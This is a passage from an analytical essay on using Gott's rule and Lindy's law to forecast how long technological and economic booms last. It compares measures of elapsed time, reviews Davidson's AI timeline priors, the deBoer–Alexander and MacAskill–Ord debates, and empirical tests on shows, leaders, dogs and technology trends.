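Turchin's second forecast is one case of a general result. The derivation and the figures below are this text's own calculation.

Suppose the clock is a running total, such as all the research ever done, and the total grows at a steady rate *g*. In *s* years it will be e^(*gs*) times its present size, so the boom will have added e^(*gs*) − 1 times the present total. Gott's rule gives a probability of 1/(1+*Y*) that at least *Y* times the present total is still to come. Putting e^(*gs*) − 1 in place of *Y* gives

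*P*(the boom lasts at least *s* more years) = 1/(1 + e^(*gs*) − 1) = e^(−*gs*)

The boom's age is no longer in the formula. The hazard is the same every year and equals the growth rate *g*, so if the total grows by 5% a year, the boom has about a 5% chance of ending in any given year. Gott's rule then gives a median remaining life of ln 2/*g*, which is one doubling time, whether the total has already doubled three times or thirty.

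On the calendar clock, by contrast, the hazard is 1/*t* and falls as the boom gets older. A comment in the forum thread *Greatest lower bound for AGI* applies the rule to a field that was then 62 years old. It spreads the rule's 50% chance evenly over the next 62 years, which gives a 0.81% chance each year that the field produces artificial general intelligence. The rule gives about 1.6% for the first year and less each year after that.

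A radioactive atom also has a constant hazard, and Monton and Kierland report that Gott treated atoms with a known decay rate as an exception to his rule. Nobody knows a decay rate for booms. The growth rate has the same role in the formula, but only because the forecaster chose to measure the boom in research instead of years.

Naudé estimates that the world economy grew by an average of 1.84% a year between 1750 and 2023. If the age of industrial growth is measured by cumulative output, and output keeps growing at that rate, the median remaining life is about 38 years and the 95% interval is about 1.4 to 200 years. Measured in calendar years, the median was 326 years and the interval went up to 12,714. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which would shorten the output-based median to 23 years. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, as in hyperbolic growth, the median gets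 shorter as the boom gets older.

The simple formula assumes that the total has been growing at the same rate for a very long time. If a boom began *t* years ago and we count only what it has produced since then, it will last at least *s* more years with probability (1 − e^(−*gt*))/(e^(*gs*) − e^(−*gt*)). With growth of 1.84% a year, this gives the medians in the last column.

| Start | Median remaining life, counting years | Median remaining life, counting output |
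|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 326 years | 38 years |
| 1760 | 266 years | 37 years |
| 1870 | 156 years | 36 years |
| 2019 | 7 years | 6 years |

If we measure the industrial boom by output, its start date hardly matters, because most of its output is recent. The start date still matters for a young boom, whose output hasn't had time to grow much. If the AI boom began in 2019 and its research doubles every five years, the median estimate is that it will last about three and a half more years.

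A clock can also speed up without growing exponentially. If the running total is proportional to the boom's age raised to the power *k*, Gott's rule on that clock gives a probability of (*t*/(*t* + *s*))^*k* that the boom lasts at least *s* more years. This is Lindy's law with *a* equal to *k*. For example, if total research has grown with the square of the boom's age, *a* is 2. So two people who agree about how fragile booms are may still disagree about *a* because they are counting different things.

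### Can anything settle which clock to use?

In a single paper, Naudé measures the age of industrial civilization in years and that of the human species in births. About 117 billion people have been born, so there is an even chance that at least another 117 billion will be. At the current rate of 134 million births a year, that would take 873 years. But if the world's population falls to 2.9 billion by 2200 and stays there, he calculates that the last of those births will come around the year 5475. Converting a number of births into a date therefore requires a forecast of the birth rate.

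Bostrom gives a reason for counting births rather than years when applying Gott's rule to our species. The population has grown so much that most people have lived late in human history so far, so picking a random person is not the same as picking a random year. In a passage quoted in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, the writer Freddie deBoer compares one lifetime with the 300,000 years of human existence. A century is about 0.03% of that time, but the people alive today are about 7% of everyone who has ever lived.

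For a boom, the equivalent would be to count the people who live through it. There is good reason to do this only if the forecast depends on how observers are spread through the boom, and by Caves's cancellation argument it doesn't. The forecast does depend on the prior over total lengths, which has to be scale-free in some measure of length. Someone with no idea how many years booms last may also have no idea how much research or output they involve, and Gott's rule gives a different forecast for each measure. Jaynes's proof doesn't settle which to use, because it covers a change of units, such as minutes to years, and the number of research papers per year isn't fixed.

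Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, estimated the probability that AI able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human would exist by the end of 2036, given that it didn't exist at the end of 2020. He made this forecast using several measures of time. He deliberately ignored how capable AI systems had become, so his results are starting points rather than up-to-date forecasts.

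Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial and assumes that every possible chance of success is equally likely. Counting from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College founded AI research as a field, it gives a 20% chance of success by 2036. Gott's rule gives the same answer, since in 2020 the field was 64 years old and 2036 was 16 years away. Davidson rejected the 20% because Laplace's rule would also have given the field a 50% chance of success in its first year. He replaced that 50% with 1 in 300, and the forecast fell to 4%. This is much the same as adding 300 years to the age of AI research and then applying Gott's rule.

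The 4% comes from counting calendar years. Davidson got 8% when he counted the work of researchers instead, and 15% when he counted the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems, though he also gave half the weight in the 15% figure to a much later start. The start date mattered less than what he counted: moving it from 1956 to 2000 raised the calendar forecast from 9% to 12% under his more optimistic assumptions. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that he also considered starting in ancient times, because people have always tried to automate parts of their work. He weighted each year by the world's population or economic growth in that year, so ancient years counted for little and the conclusions hardly changed.

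Turchin and Davidson both counted research, but Turchin treated every new publication as an equal step, while Davidson treated every 1% increase in the total as an equal step because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort needed. The economist Robin Hanson similarly counts doublings of the world economy. When research grows by the same percentage each year, 1% increases come at regular intervals, so counting them is equivalent to counting years. Davidson's forecast doubled only because he thought AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. With the same 11% growth, Turchin's method would have given an 81% chance of an end by 2036, about ten times Davidson's figure.

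In Turchin's method, each 1% increase in the total has a 1% chance of being the last. Davidson's 8% implies a chance of roughly 1 in 2,000 for each 1% increase. He based his estimate on how long other ambitious technologies had taken, which is the kind of evidence Gott's rule is supposed to do without.

A forecaster can justify a choice of clock by explaining what ends booms. If wars and political upheavals end them, and these are about as common in one decade as in another, it makes sense to count years. If booms end when researchers exhaust a limited stock of discoveries, the forecaster should count research, because every project uses up some of the stock. Output is the natural choice for Naudé, who expects growth to end when the economy's burden on the planet becomes too great.

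A forecast may need more than one measure of time. This Week @ UCSD (2009) describes a researcher named Wells, who considered both natural and man-made hazards and estimated that humanity has a half-life of 8.6 billion "people centuries". Wells didn't convert this into years, but at today's population of a little over 8 billion it would be about one century. Counting people makes sense for the dangers that people create, but not for asteroid strikes, which don't become more likely as the population grows.

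Anyone who knows enough about the mechanism to choose a clock may also know enough to estimate a time scale without Gott's rule. Someone who expects growth to end when a mineral runs out, for example, can look up the reserves. The rule is most useful to someone who knows what is being used up but not how much is left. Research might be such a case, because discoveries may well get harder to find as researchers make the easy ones, and nobody knows how many remain.

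In that case Turchin chose a good clock, and a research boom has an even chance of ending within one more doubling. But if each discovery makes the next one easier, more research doesn't bring the end closer, and there is no reason to use the amount of research done to measure how much of the boom is over. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme example.

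## Whether people living in a boom are random observers

In his 1993 paper, Gott asks readers to assume only that they are "a random intelligent observer". A tourist who happens to visit the Berlin Wall comes fairly close to that. But a technological boom usually prompts people to ask how long it will last, for example through a new machine or a worry about their job, and it may do so more often at some stages than at others.

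The wedding guest is an extreme case, because an hour into the marriage Gott's rule would give it even odds of ending within the next hour. Gott also makes an exception for the universe, because intelligent observers appeared long after the Big Bang and so see only part of its history. Booms have a milder version of the same problem. Few people in 1760 can have known that a long period of growth was starting. If growth became obvious only around 1830, say, the people who could ask about it are spread over the years since 1830. The rule should then use an age of 196 years instead of 266, which shortens the median forecast by about a quarter.

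### When people ask

Suppose interest in a boom depends on what fraction of its life is over. If we keep Gott's scale-free prior for the booms people ask about, the chance that a boom will last at least as long again equals the share of people asking who do so in the first half of a boom's life. The table applies this to a 50-year-old boom.

| When people ask | Chance of at least another 50 years | Median remaining life |
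|---|---|---|
| Evenly throughout (Gott's rule) | 50% | 50 years |
| Mostly early, with interest falling steadily to zero at the end | 75% | 121 years |
| Mostly around the midpoint, with interest rising and then falling steadily | 50% | 50 years |
| Mostly late, with interest rising steadily from zero | 25% | 21 years |

Gott's forecast is too short if people ask mostly early in a boom and too long if they ask mostly late. If they ask mostly at the peak, the result depends on when the peak comes. If it comes at the midpoint, the median is right but the range is too wide: Gott's 50% interval would be correct 75% of the time. But some booms might peak just before they collapse. If everybody asked when a boom was 90% over, a 50-year-old boom would have less than six years left, and Gott's rule would still give a median forecast of 50 more years.

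Nobody inside a boom knows what fraction of it is over, so people's interest in how long it will last may well depend on something else. For example, journalists might write about every boom in its first ten years, however long it eventually lasts. In that case, if they are writing about a boom in year five, we learn only that it has reached year five. The forecast then depends entirely on how long booms usually last, as it did in Caves's analysis. Without a record of when people asked about earlier booms, we can't tell whether Gott's rule is biased, or in which direction.

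### Most people live in populous centuries

When Ferris asked his friends how long humanity would last, most of them guessed either less than 200 years or more than ten million. These guesses fall on opposite sides of Gott's 95% interval. In Ferris's 1999 *New Yorker* article, as quoted by the website Farnam Street, Gott responded that people like to place themselves near the beginning of things or near a catastrophic end because it is more dramatic.

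Gott repeated his 1997 answer to the objection that our epoch really is special. He said that most people live in populous centuries, which produce more discoveries, and added that most people also come from cities and nations of above-average size.

Counting people instead of years is a good answer to the objection. About 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so counting this way makes our own time roughly 200 times less surprising.

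If a boom raises the population, the people who live through it are not spread evenly over its years. Gott's rule assumes that they observe the boom at a random time, so it doesn't fit them. In a 200-year boom in which the population doubles every 50 years, more than half of the total person-years fall in the last 50 years and only 7% in the first 50. The median person-year comes about 154 years in. Gott's rule would give someone living then a median of another 154 years, when only 46 remain. Gott could avoid this by counting people instead of years, but if the total grows at a steady rate, the median time remaining is then about one doubling time, whatever the boom's age.

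Gott has a similar explanation for why shoppers so often find themselves in the longest queue at the supermarket. As Ferris reports it, a shopper is a random member of the crowd waiting to pay, and so is more likely to be in a long queue than a short one. This explains which queue a shopper is in, but not how many people are ahead. Shoppers also tend to wonder about the queue when they have just joined it and are at the back.

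### Is it unlikely that we live at a turning point?

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), deBoer uses the title phrase for a broader assumption than Gott's. He wants commentators to assume that we are not living in a particularly important period of human history unless they have extraordinary evidence that we are.

DeBoer's main target was the writer Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to transform the world soon. DeBoer takes the human species to be about 250,000 years old and allows it another 50,000. If Harari lives to 100, his life will cover 0.33% of that history by deBoer's figure, so deBoer argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence for the most important period to overlap with it. He adds that human psychology inclines everyone to overrate their own time.

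The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the people deBoer had criticised, replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He first corrected the arithmetic: 100 years out of 300,000 is 0.033%. The correction makes deBoer's coincidence ten times more remarkable, but Alexander's main objection is that important events don't have to be spread evenly over the calendar. He distinguishes three cases:

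- Asteroid strikes are about equally likely in any year, so deBoer's method is right for them.
- Great playwrights are spread over people, so the chance that the greatest one ever is alive now is about 7%.
- Inventions are spread over technical and economic progress, and a large share of that progress is recent.

For the third case, he estimated how much of all progress so far happened during deBoer's lifetime. He read the productivity figures roughly off a chart. A logarithmic measure counts each doubling equally, so a tenfold rise in crop yields thousands of years ago counts for more than a 1% improvement today.

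| Measure of progress | Share during deBoer's lifetime |
|---|---|
| World output | 66% |
| World output, logarithmic | 20% |
| Productivity | 35% |
| Productivity, logarithmic | 15% |

Alexander estimated a 15% chance that the greatest single advance so far falls within deBoer's lifetime. He then borrowed Robin Hanson's definition of a singularity as an economic change on the scale of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. There have been two such changes, so he doubled the 15% and got about a 30% chance of another one in our lifetime.

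Alexander's objection to counting years is correct, and deBoer's own history supports it. DeBoer thinks the inventions of about 1830 to 1970, such as electrification, modern sanitation and flight, matter far more than anything since. Those 140 years are less than 0.05% of his 300,000 years. If so much of what matters happened in so little time, a random year is a poor guide to when the next important thing will happen.

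Alexander's other examples are weaker. He says that humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in the Petrov nuclear incident of 1983, and that the biggest climate shock is happening now, both within deBoer's lifetime. But he concedes in a note that a larger, more gradual climate change happened 130,000 years ago. The two events also aren't independent, since both depend on industrial technology.

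The 15% also depends on where the count starts. World output tripled from $40 trillion to $120 trillion during deBoer's life. That is 20% of all logarithmic growth only if the count starts when world output was about $500 billion. Starting from an economy a hundred times smaller would reduce the share to 11%. This is a modest change, and Alexander says his choices could shift the results by a factor of two or three. Even at a third of his estimate, the chance would be about 150 times deBoer's corrected figure.

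Alexander's arithmetic in reaching 30% is fine. If two changes each have a 15% chance of falling in a given lifetime, the chance of at least one is 28%. But two cases are very few to estimate a rate from. He also treats a share of past progress as a forecast, which works only if the coming decades bring about as much progress as the recent ones did. He therefore has to assume that the boom continues, so his 30% can't be used to judge whether it will.

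In his rejoinder, *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer argues that we are "definitionally more likely to live in ordinary times than extraordinary". This doesn't follow from the definition, because most people will live in extraordinary times if those times are populous enough. He also argues that, by Alexander's reasoning, someone in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had as much reason as we do to think their times extraordinary.

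That point is stronger than it first appears, but it doesn't favour deBoer. People in all three decades would have been right to think they were living through extraordinary change, and would have been wrong only if each had concluded that their own decade was the decisive one.

### The most influential time in history

The philosopher William MacAskill had already made a more careful argument for a conclusion like deBoer's in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He calls a time influential if resources spent directly on doing good, rather than invested for later, would do an unusual amount of good for the long-run future. He doubts that our time is the most influential ever.

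He starts with a very low prior that ours is the most influential century. Civilization might last a trillion years, and if we give that a 0.01% chance, we should expect at least a million centuries. This suggests a prior of 1 in a million, or 1 in 100,000 if we consider only the first tenth of that history. To raise the prior from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, we would need evidence about 10,000 times as likely to appear in the most influential century as in any other.

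MacAskill doubts that we have such evidence, because many past centuries must have seemed decisive to the people in them. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020), a later version of the argument, quotes Li Si, a Qin dynasty philosopher, urging his ruler to unify the world: "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages." If about one ordinary century in a hundred offers evidence as strong as ours, a prior of 1 in 100,000 rises only to 1 in 1,000. MacAskill's own estimate in 2019 was between 0.1% and 1%, though he called it very unstable.

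His prior comes from what Bostrom called the self-sampling assumption, which says that before looking at the evidence, you should treat yourself as equally likely to be any of the people who ever live. He applies this assumption to a person's influence, as Gott applied the idea of a random observer to position in time.

Ord objected to the prior in a comment on the 2019 essay. He argued that some decisive events, such as human extinction, can happen only once, so the probability that the event comes in a particular century should fall as we look further ahead. Suppose each century has the same unknown chance of the event, and 2,000 centuries have passed without it. By Laplace's rule, the chance for the next century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to count people rather than centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%. With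 a different prior for the unknown chance, he got 2.5%. He noted that Gott's reasoning leads to the same kind of prior.

MacAskill replied that Ord's prior gives badly wrong answers for other superlatives. The first person would have to give themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions more people were coming. The answer also depends on the start date, which could be the origin of our species or the beginning of the Industrial Revolution. Ord answered that he would use his prior only when the total population was very uncertain or when an early event ruled out later ones.

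Another commenter's example probably separates the two views best. The first year that anyone is named Steve is likely to come early in the history of names, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time. A boom ends only once under any fixed definition, so forecasting its end is like forecasting the first Steve, and Ord's reasoning fits it better. MacAskill's prior suits questions such as whether this is the fastest decade of progress there will ever be.

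The low prior also depends on being sure of a vast future. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, points out that if the number of people still to come is uncertain, we should average the chances for each possible population, rather than calculate one chance from the average population. Suppose that civilization is equally likely to last ten more centuries or a million more. The chance that ours is the most influential of those to come is 1 in 10 in the short future and 1 in a million in the long one, which averages to about 5%. Using the average length of about 500,000 centuries would instead give 1 in 500,000.

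Mogensen's correction doesn't refute MacAskill's exact claim, because by 2020 MacAskill had defined it to include an astronomically large future population. But people who worry that civilization may end soon don't assume such a future, and for them the prior doesn't have to be tiny.

### Being in a boom and knowing where in it we are

All of these priors are estimates of how likely we were, before looking around, to find ourselves at an unusual time. Ordinary observation can outweigh a low prior. Alexander gives the example of a newborn, who has only a 0.05% chance of being born in Los Angeles but should become nearly certain of it on seeing the Hollywood sign through the window. A reader commenting on deBoer's essay compared him to an airline passenger who, just after a wing has come off, calculates that crashes are rare.

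Change is unusually fast now compared with the slow growth of almost all recorded history. That is much easier to check than MacAskill's question about influence. But knowing that we are in a boom doesn't tell us whether we are near its beginning or its end.

MacAskill thinks fast growth is the strongest reason to consider our era unusually influential. He says that if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that our time is among the most influential 10,000 years. But he thinks fast growth gives no reason to single out the present century over another in the next few millennia.

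The same applies to the end of a boom. Suppose that human history lasts 300,000 years and contains one boom, which lasts either 300 years or 3,000. A random year has a 0.1% chance of falling in the shorter boom and a 1% chance of falling in the longer one. DeBoer could call living in either one an unlikely coincidence. Yet if we are now in year 266 of the boom, the shorter one has 34 years left and the longer one has 2,734. Knowing that we were unlikely to live in a boom doesn't tell us which of the two we are in.

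By Caves's cancellation argument, learning that the boom is in its 266th year leaves us with whatever odds we gave the two lengths at the start. DeBoer's principle might seem to favour the longer boom, because the longer a boom lasts, the less special we are for living in it, but learning the boom's age removes this advantage.

To estimate better how long the boom will last, we need evidence about the boom itself. DeBoer offers some when he says growth fell sharply about 50 years ago and the great inventions came before 1970. If he is right, the fastest part of the boom may already be over, which would be a far better reason to expect it to end soon than the shortness of a human life.

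## Tests of the rule on known lifetimes and trends

Many of Gott's forecasts will take centuries to check, but Broadway shows close much sooner. On 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published his paper, Gott found 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in *The New Yorker*. He phoned every theatre to ask how long its show had been open, then calculated a 95% interval for the rest of each run. By 1999, according to Ferris's article as quoted by Farnam Street, 36 of the shows had closed, each within its predicted interval. In his 2007 paper, Gott reported that 40 had closed, all within their intervals, and that the other four had already passed their lower limits. He gave figures for five of the closed shows.

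| Show | Age on 27 May 1993 | 95% interval for the rest of the run | Actual rest of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marisol* | 7 days | 4 hours to 9 months | 10 days |
| *Kiss of the Spider Woman* | 24 days | 15 hours to 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| *Oleanna* | 226 days | 6 days to 24 years | 234 days |
| *Miss Saigon* | 777 days | 20 days to 83 years | 7.7 years |
| *Cats* | 3,885 days | 100 days to 415 years | 7.3 years |

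If each show had a 5% chance of falling outside its interval, we would expect about two misses among the 44, and the chance of no misses would be about 10%. A perfect score is therefore a little better than the rule predicts, which may mean that the intervals are too wide for shows.

Gott's larger test covered the 313 heads of state and government who were in office on the same day. By July 2003 he could decide 312 cases, assuming that nobody would stay in office past the age of 100. The interval was right for 295 leaders, a success rate of 94.55%. It was wrong for 17, very close to the 15 or 16 misses that the rule predicts.

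### What a 95% success rate shows

The example of the 100-year booms showed that Gott's intervals should be right about 95% of the time on an arbitrary date, even if the rule gives bad odds at any known age. Human lifetimes show the same thing. Gott calculated from actuarial tables that his interval would be right for 96% of the people alive in 1993. Yet the rule gives a 50-year-old an even chance of reaching 100 and, as Caves pointed out, a one in three chance of living past 150.

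Gott acknowledged that the interval does worst for the very young and the very old. It gives a one-year-old at most 39 more years, but nearly all live longer. It gives a 90-year-old at least 2.3 more years, but many die sooner. Few people are that young or old at any one time, so the overall success rate is still high.

The tests check that 27 May 1993 wasn't an unusual date. If most of the 44 shows had opened the day before, many would have run for more than 39 times their age on that date, and the rule would have failed.

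There is better evidence that a leader's time in office helps predict how much longer they will last. The political scientists Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle studied 2,256 leaders and concluded, in a passage Gott quotes, that they could predict this more confidently from time in power than from any other variable they examined. This supports the general idea behind Lindy's law, at least for leaders, but it doesn't establish Gott's exact odds, because time in power could be a good predictor under many other patterns.

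Gott also compared three 95% intervals for how much longer President Clinton, then 127 days into his presidency, would stay in office. Gott's rule gave between 3 and 4,953 more days. The record of earlier presidents gave 72 to 4,295. A calculation that included the two-term limit and the chances of death, resignation and re-election gave 226 to 2,796. Clinton left after 2,795 days, so all three intervals were correct. Gott compares his rule to a telescope that locates an X-ray source within a large box, which is still correct even if a better telescope can draw a smaller one. This is a fair defence of the interval, but the rule also gave Clinton an even chance of leaving office within the next 127 days, which nobody who knew the length of a presidential term would have believed.

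Comparing two forecasts is more informative than counting successes. Glanz (2000), in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, recalled asking Gott in 1996 when the Chicago White Sox would next win baseball's World Series, which they had last won in 1917. Gott was 95% confident that they would not win in the next two years but would win before 5077. They won in 2005, and Gott counts this as a success. Caves calculated that the rule had given only a 10% chance of a win by then. If all 30 clubs had an equal chance every year, the probability was 26%. The win therefore favours the equal-chance model by 2.6 to 1, which is weak evidence against the rule.

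### Caves's dogs

In late 1999 Caves emailed his physics department at the University of New Mexico to ask who owned a dog. He listed 24 dogs with their dates of birth, had the list notarized and put it in his personnel file. Six of the dogs were more than ten years old. Gott's rule gave each an even chance of living to twice its age, so for each one Caves offered Gott a $1,000 bet that it wouldn't, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour.

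By his own rule, Gott had an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $1,000 on each dog, so he could expect to gain $3,000 over the six bets, with only an 11% chance of losing money overall. Caves gave the expected gain as $6,000 in his 2000 paper but as $3,000 in his 2008 paper, which is correct for these stakes.

Gott said that Caves had chosen the six dogs unfairly and that the formula applied to all 24. According to Glanz, he added, "I just don't do bets." Caves contacted the owners in May and June 2008 and learned that all six had died. None had reached twice the age it was when Caves chose it. Under Gott's rule, the chance of that was 1 in 64.

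Gott, however, counted the same dogs as a success. All 24 were still alive in April 2000, and each had passed its lower limit. Unless a dog broke the longevity record of 29.4 years, only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, could outlive their upper limits, so Gott expected a success rate of at least 92%. Even the six old dogs died within their 95% intervals, because the interval for an 11-year-old dog runs from just over three months to 429 years of further life. Intervals that wide did not reveal that the rule's even-odds forecast had failed for all six.

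Gott is right that a sample of old dogs isn't a random sample of dogs. But he also says that the formula should work for your own dog, because your dog is unlikely to be special. Someone whose dog is 12 already knows that it is old. Similarly, anyone who forecasts the end of a boom from its age is forecasting for a boom of that age, and can't rely on the average over booms of all ages.

The bet on dogs' lifespans is a harsh test of the rule because everybody knows roughly how long dogs live, and Gott prefers actuarial data where they exist. It shows that the rule fails when lifetimes have a strong time scale, as dogs' lifespans do, but it doesn't show whether booms have one.

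### How people forecast everyday durations

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, tested whether people's forecasts take account of time scales. They asked two groups of undergraduates, one of 208 and one of 142, to predict a total from a single number. For example, a student might learn that a man was 39, that a film had taken $10 million or that a pharaoh had ruled for 11 years. The researchers compared the answers with forecasts based on real records, including 5,302 film grosses, the careers of 2,150 members of Congress and the reigns of 126 pharaohs.

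The best forecast depends on how the totals are distributed. Lifespans cluster around 75 years, so 75 is a sensible guess for a man of 18, 39 or 51. Film takings follow a power law, and the researchers' best guess for the total was about one and a half times the takings so far. For reigns and careers in Congress, the best guess was the time already served plus a fixed number of years.

The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the best forecasts for lifespans, film lengths, film takings, poem lengths and careers in Congress. Gott's rule would have doubled the number every time, predicting that an 18-year-old would die at 36 and that a film that had been running for 110 minutes would last 220. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that the students weren't using a single all-purpose prior like Gott's.

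The students were less accurate about pharaohs' reigns. Their answers had the right pattern but were too high. Another 35 students put a typical reign at 30 years, when the true median was closer to 16, and the size of the error was consistent with that overestimate. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students may have been thinking of modern monarchs and not adjusting enough for shorter lives in ancient Egypt.

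Part of this error may come from the researchers' formula, which contains the same mistake as the calculation Gott endorsed. For a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years, it gives a median of about 6.5 more years, while Caves's method gives about 10 from the same records. The students' answers implied about 12, so they may have been more accurate than the paper suggests.

A reply, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, objects that the results are averages over many people. The accuracy may come mainly from combining their guesses, in which case a single forecaster should be less confident. Someone estimating the length of a boom is probably worse off than the students were with the pharaohs, because even experts don't agree on a list of past booms.

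### How often "as long again" is close

Even a well-calibrated forecast may rarely be close. The forum post *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* gives the example of the bathing machine, a wooden cart in which swimmers changed before entering the sea. The earliest evidence of one is an engraving from 1735, and they had almost disappeared by the early 1920s, so they lasted about 185 years. If someone had forecast every year that bathing machines would last as long again as they already had, the forecast total lifespan would have been within 25% of the true one only from 1805 to 1851, about a quarter of the time.

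The post concludes that the Lindy effect is usually wrong. Doubling the present age of something comes within 25% of its true lifespan only when between 37.5% and 62.5% of that lifespan is over, which is a quarter of its life. This is true of anything, however long it lasts, so the result is not specific to bathing machines.

The author also searched for a better multiple of a technology's age than two. The best was 1.25, which gives a 100-year-old technology another 25 years. This forecast is close during the last 40% of a technology's life but not before, and it is too short for the first 80%. Doubling the age is close less often but is well calibrated. Even so, someone who doubles the age of a 50-year-old boom to forecast another 50 years shouldn't expect to be roughly right.

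### Do technological trends continue?

The lifetimes of shows, leaders and dogs are a poor test of Gott's rule for booms, because a boom is a trend and ends when improvement slows down. To test the rule on booms, we would need to know how long trends last before they slow down.

The closest large test is in Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They collected cost records for 53 technologies and, for various past dates, forecast later costs using only the earlier records. Their costs followed very different trends. After inflation, the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Nuclear electricity generally became two or three times more expensive, and the price of coal had no long-term trend in 150 years.

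In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount each year, which is the trend, plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so forecasts get worse the further ahead they go. Forecasts are also worse when the record is short, because the forecaster has to estimate the trend from it. If the yearly shocks have variance *K*² and the record contains *m* yearly changes, the error in a forecast *τ* years ahead has variance

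*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. They are equal when the forecast horizon, *τ*, equals the length of the record, *m*. A longer record therefore supports a longer forecast, much as a greater age does under Gott's rule. But the model assumes that the underlying trend never changes, so it gives no probabilities for when the trend will end.

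Several of the 53 trends had clear breaks. Farmer and Lafond didn't model the breaks, but the breaks still affected their forecast errors. They found that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. This is good evidence for extending a trend a few years ahead, but much weaker evidence about a boom that might last a century, because many of the records had only 15 or 20 data points. Farmer and Lafond also mention studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

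Trends can also speed up suddenly. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), examined 38 trends for sudden jumps. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. For example, if a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

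Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one jump that equaled more than a century of progress and was clearly off the earlier trend. The first nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats 32% as a rough upper limit for technology in general. Even in this sample, jumps of more than a century accounted for only 14% of progress on average.

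The number of breaks also depends on the curve used to describe the trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had 11 jumps of more than ten years between 1637 and 1876 if we expect linear or exponential growth, but none if we expect hyperbolic growth. Anyone applying Gott's rule to ship size therefore has to choose a curve before they can say how old the trend is.

### Trends that flattened and trends that didn't

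AI Impacts counted jumps, but people are more likely to worry about a boom slowing down. Airspeed records, for example, rose by about 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set a new record. They then rose much faster for a time, but stopped rising in 1976. Scott Alexander explains in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) that engineers improved each type of engine until it reached its limits, then replaced it with a better one. The last type reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

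Gott's rule would have been little help in predicting when airspeed would stop growing. In 1976, the growth was 73 years old counting from 1903, or 20 counting from the faster growth after 1956. The median forecast was therefore another 73 or 20 years of growth, but airspeed grew no further. An engineer who knew the limits of the engines could have made a much better forecast.

Alexander's main examples are forecasters who made the opposite mistake. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but it continued at the same rate. The United Nations likewise kept predicting that falling birth rates would flatten, but they kept falling. Alexander also includes a recent curve for AI time horizons. He argues that trends must flatten eventually, but not necessarily at the moment someone analyses them. He recommends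 Lindy's law as the default for a trend that nobody understands.

These examples are a useful warning against assuming that fast growth must be nearly over. They don't show how often such forecasts are wrong, because Alexander chose cases where the forecasts had failed. A list of failed inventions and abandoned speed records would make trends look much more fragile. Alexander also concedes that South Korea's birth rate may have flattened last year.

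A long run of failed forecasts is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a trend lasts 30 years, a forecaster who predicts every year that it will end within 12 months will be wrong 29 times and right once, while one who predicts every year that it will continue will be right 29 times and miss the only change that matters. Both records follow from the trend's length and show no skill at spotting its end. Gott's rule instead gives a 20-year-old trend about a 5% chance of ending in the next year, so anyone who thinks the end is imminent needs evidence beyond the trend's age.

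A better method would be to adapt Gott's test of Broadway shows. Someone could list every technological trend that people were following on a past date, such as 1 January 1990, and record how old each one was then and when it stopped holding. The list would have to include obscure trends and those that still hold. If Gott's rule applies to trends, about half of the ten-year-old ones should have lasted at least another ten years, and about half of the 50-year-old ones at least another 50. Checking each age group separately would avoid the weakness in Gott's own tests.

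## The objection that a singularity makes past trends useless

A complete list of past trends and how long they lasted wouldn't persuade someone who expects a singularity to break with all of them. The people who first predicted such a break disagreed about what would make the future different, and some relied heavily on past trends.

### Where the objection comes from

In the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. Progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does at zero. Ulam and von Neumann inferred a future break from past acceleration.

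Ulam adds that von Neumann forecast politics by extrapolating from history. Most of his guesses about the events leading to the Second World War were right. After the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, but it didn't.

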